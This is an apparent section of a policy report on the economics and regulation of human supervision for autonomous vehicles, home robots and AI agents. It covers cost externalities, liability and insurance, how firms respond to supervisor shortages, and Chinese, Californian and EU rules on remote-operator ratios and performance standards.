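The evidence is mixed on what companies do when supervision is short. The OpenAI team that ran out of time to check quality made human review optional, as the model predicts. Medical device makers mostly kept their products from learning, and Zoox runs fewer cars when its remote staff are too busy. Companies seem more willing to limit learning or deployment when mistakes can injure people and a regulator is watching. This fits a part of the model in which a company's verification budget depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

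### When the firm does not pay for the harm

Suppose a firm spends $4 an hour supervising a machine, and the supervision prevents $10 an hour of expected harm. Society gains a net $6 an hour. But the firm bears only 30% of the harm, so supervision saves it $3 and costs it $4. If the firm stops supervising, it gains $1 an hour and everyone else loses $7.

The firm may also keep running a machine that should now be switched off. Suppose the machine earns $8 an hour before supervision and harm, and causes $12 of expected harm without supervision or $2 with it. The results per hour are:

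| | Firm's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Run with supervision | $3.40 | $2 |
| Run without supervision | $4.40 | −$4 |
| Switch off | $0 | $0 |

The firm chooses the worst option for society.

In this example, a firm will supervise only if it bears more than 40% of the harm, because $4 is 40% of $10. If a shortage doubles the cost of supervision to $8, the firm has to bear more than 80%. A shortage therefore leads more firms to make the wrong choice, although each wrong choice now costs society $2 an hour instead of $6. If supervision cost $12, even a firm that paid for all the harm would be right to stop supervising, and it would then have to consider whether to run the machine at all.

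Liability law can raise the firm's share by making it compensate people it harms. This works best when the harm is large and easy to trace. If a stalled robotaxi delays 300 drivers by two minutes each, they lose ten hours in total, but none will sue over two minutes. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) similarly complains on behalf of California's cities that existing law does not require robotaxi companies to send help when their cars crash or block a road, which can leave the problem to local emergency crews. Liability is also weak against a small company that would go bankrupt before it paid.

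Insurance addresses the bankruptcy problem, but it encourages supervision only if supervised firms pay lower premiums. If an insurer charges $5 an hour less for a supervised fleet, a firm comes out ahead by spending $4 an hour on supervision. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete increasingly on whether they can guarantee results and pay for failures. They also want standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit, because insurers need them to set premiums.

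Fleets of machines that keep learning are difficult to insure. Last year's accidents may be a poor guide to how this month's software will behave, and one bad update could cause claims from thousands of machines at once. Only a few large companies may be able to carry that risk, and Catalini and colleagues also expect this concentration.

Reputational damage can make a company's losses larger than the harm it caused. Cruise never recovered from its 2023 crash. California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) attributes the loss of the company's permit to claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the part where the car dragged a pedestrian. Severe penalties for visible harm can also tempt a company to hide it. Concern for reputation does little to prevent harm that nobody can trace to its source, such as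 a security flaw that an unsupervised coding agent left in a shared program.

### What companies do when supervisors are scarce

A company that cannot afford enough supervision for its current plans has six main options. Each has at least one documented case, although a shortage of supervisors was not always the reason:

- Run a smaller fleet. Besides Zoox, Cruise halved its fleet in August 2023 by agreement with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), after its cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at junctions.
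- Serve a narrower area. After the San Francisco outage, Waymo resumed service everywhere except where the power was still out.
- Reduce autonomy. The truck developer Aurora put human safety operators back in its trucks after a short period without them, according to EVMagz.
- Charge more. Robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China, as the International Energy Agency found, though expensive hardware is also a reason.
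- Hire abroad. Waymo does this in the Philippines.
- Supervise less. OpenAI's coding team did this when it let agents take over most code review.

Running fewer cars or closing part of the service area suits a sudden surge, because a company can do either within minutes. Hiring abroad takes months but can solve a lasting shortage of routine staff. Higher prices work only if customers have no cheaper alternative, and taxi customers usually have one.

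Reducing a system's autonomy can worsen a shortage of human supervision. A truck with an operator on board, for example, uses more human hours than one with occasional remote help. Putting an operator on board makes sense only if the company can find drivers more easily than qualified remote staff, or if the truck needs help too quickly for a remote person to provide it.

Of the six options, only reducing supervision lets a company cut its wage bill immediately while keeping its fleet, operating area, level of autonomy and prices the same. It will often look like the cheapest option if other people bear most of the harm.

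### Safety monitors and home robots

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, before its software could run the service alone, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor the driving. In January 2026 it began to offer some rides without a monitor in the car. A monitor costs about as much per ride as a taxi driver, so putting one in every car makes financial sense only if what the monitors observe helps the company remove them later.

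Removing the onboard monitor from a car shifts some of the work to remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a car with nobody on board needs far more rigorous safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car only at low speed, which might clear a blocked lane but cannot replace a monitor who can stop a moving car at once.

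Remote operation can be cheaper for home robots because most housework can wait, so a company can schedule sessions to keep its operators busy nearly all day. When 1X opened orders for its Neo home robot in October 2025, it offered owners scheduled sessions in which a remote operator would guide the robot through chores it could not yet do.

The amount of help a robot needs affects cost more than how efficiently the company schedules its operators. Suppose operators earn $30 an hour and are busy 80% of the time. Two minutes of help with a load of laundry costs $1.25, while an hour of full remote control costs $37.50. Paying someone $30 an hour to do the housework in person would be cheaper. Remote control for whole chores is therefore hard to justify for long unless the operators earn much less or the robot learns from them.

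Privacy also limits who can supervise a robot in a home. Some owners will not want a stranger to see their bedroom through the robot's cameras, and others may allow it only while they are out. So a company could have enough operators and still be unable to help a particular robot when it gets stuck.

### Laws that set the number of supervisors

China has gone furthest in setting supervision requirements by law. Its Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a driver or safety officer on board every autonomous bus and, in principle, every autonomous truck. Only fully autonomous taxis may rely on remote safety officers, with the city's approval and at least one officer for every three vehicles. Operators must also retrain their safety officers promptly after each update to the driving functions, so frequent updates take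 up supervisors' time as well as engineers'.

Pony.ai's ratio of one operator to 20 vehicles in early 2025 suggests that the guidelines no longer limited every company by then. Chinese regulators have since added a mandatory safety standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to ensure that their systems are as safe as human drivers and can be overridden. In vehicles that depend on a driver, the system will also have to check that the driver is ready to take over.

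A California bill, SB 1246, would also set a ratio of remote workers to vehicles. It originally required one worker for every three vehicles, and a later analysis by the California Assembly put the figure at one for every five. The remote staff would have to work in the United States and hold a California driver's licence, which would rule out Waymo's Philippine agents for cars in the state. The Legislature passed the bill in 2026 and sent it to the governor, as Senator Dave Cortese's office announced in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

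Another Californian bill, AB 33, would in effect set a ratio of one human operator to each vehicle. It would ban autonomous vehicles from delivering goods to homes and businesses unless a human safety operator is on board, with a fine of $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for later ones. AB 33 missed a deadline in September 2025 and had not moved by May 2026, according to a list of bills from the Solano Transportation Authority (STA, 2026).

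### Laws that set what supervisors must be able to do

The DMV's own rules, which it finalised on 28 April 2026, contain no such ratio, according to the California Assembly's overview. They require companies to train their remote staff, who must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. Remote staff need a driver's licence, but the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one is valid.

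Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to have someone who understands the car's situation answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Waymo's hotline fell far short of that standard during the San Francisco outage.

The DMV previously had to choose between leaving a company alone and suspending or revoking its permit. The rules now let it order a smaller fleet, a narrower area, shorter hours or a person on board. A responsible company would take steps like these if it ran short of supervisors, and the DMV can impose them on a company that has not.

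The rules cover supervisor fatigue less thoroughly. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. Taxi drivers in California may not exceed 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break. It seems odd to limit a taxi driver's hours but not those of someone who may have to move several cars remotely in a shift.

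Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers many more kinds of work and also sets no general ratio. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

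The AI Act does set a minimum number of reviewers in one case. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a watch list, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border work. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and they will not cover robotaxis directly because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws. How much supervision those duties require will depend largely on how courts read "effectively". For example, an employer could give one trained person 500 hiring recommendations to approve each hour, with the authority to reject any of them but only about seven seconds to read each one.

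In the United States, Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance and called for clear safety benchmarks.

### Ratios or performance standards

Fixed ratios can require far more staff than a fleet needs on an ordinary day. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, as in the earlier queueing examples. If a regulator applied California's 30-second limit to the cars' own requests and expected companies to meet it 95% of the time, the results would compare as follows:

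| Rule | Staff on duty | Cars per worker | Cost per car-hour at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker per three cars | 334 | 3 | $10.02 |
| One worker per five cars | 200 | 5 | $6.00 |
| 95% of requests answered in 30 seconds | 40 | 25 | $1.20 |

Staff would be busy 83% of the time under the 30-second rule. A company that employed 48 people so that they were busy less than 70% of the time would still have less than a quarter of the staff that SB 1246's ratio would require.

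A fixed ratio of remote workers to cars also removes much of the financial reward for learning. If the cars learn to ask for help half as often, the company saves nothing on remote staff, and its workers have less to do. With 200 workers, each is busy only 17% of the time even before the cars improve, and people who wait for rare problems tend to miss them.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that the bill treats remote drivers and remote assistants alike, although their jobs are very different, and that the bill's ratio ignores how the cars perform. The first objection is strong, because remote driving takes far more of a person's time than answering a car's questions.

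The best argument for ratios is that they provide spare staff for sudden surges in requests. If 100 of the 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, 200 workers can answer all of them immediately. The team of 40 can handle only 200 extra requests an hour, so it would need about half an hour. A company would probably not pay for that spare capacity voluntarily.

Ratios are also easy to enforce, because an inspector can count the people at their desks. Enforcing a performance standard requires data such as intervention rates, which companies refused to share with Markey's office.

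Performance standards let companies choose the cheapest way to be safe, but safety is slow to prove when accidents are rare. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a fatal accident. Waymo's fleet would take over a year to drive that far at its February 2026 mileage, and its software would change many times during that period. A company with 100 cars, each driving as much as a Waymo car, would take about 36 years.

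Regulators therefore need other evidence for small companies. The DMV asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and lets companies choose which engineering standards to rely on. It also requires most cars to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing. At 15 miles an hour, that takes about 3,300 hours, or $100,000 in wages at $30 an hour. This fixed amount of supervision costs little compared with permanently maintaining a set ratio of supervisors to vehicles across a large fleet.

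A ratio could also loosen as a company gains experience. A new company might start with one remote worker for every three cars and move to fewer workers per car once it can show that it answers requests quickly, both on ordinary days and in a simulated power cut. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, an earlier DMV draft would have required manufacturers to assess and report a maximum number of vehicles for remote operations. That approach would let a company with better cars justify a higher number, although the regulator would need enough expertise to challenge that number.

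Such a rule depends on counting the right events. The California DMV dropped its old reports on how often test vehicles left automated mode because they gave little insight into safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Most of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco outage would not have appeared in the new reports, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. To decide how many remote workers a fleet needs, the DMV would also have to know how often cars send requests for help and how long they wait for an answer.
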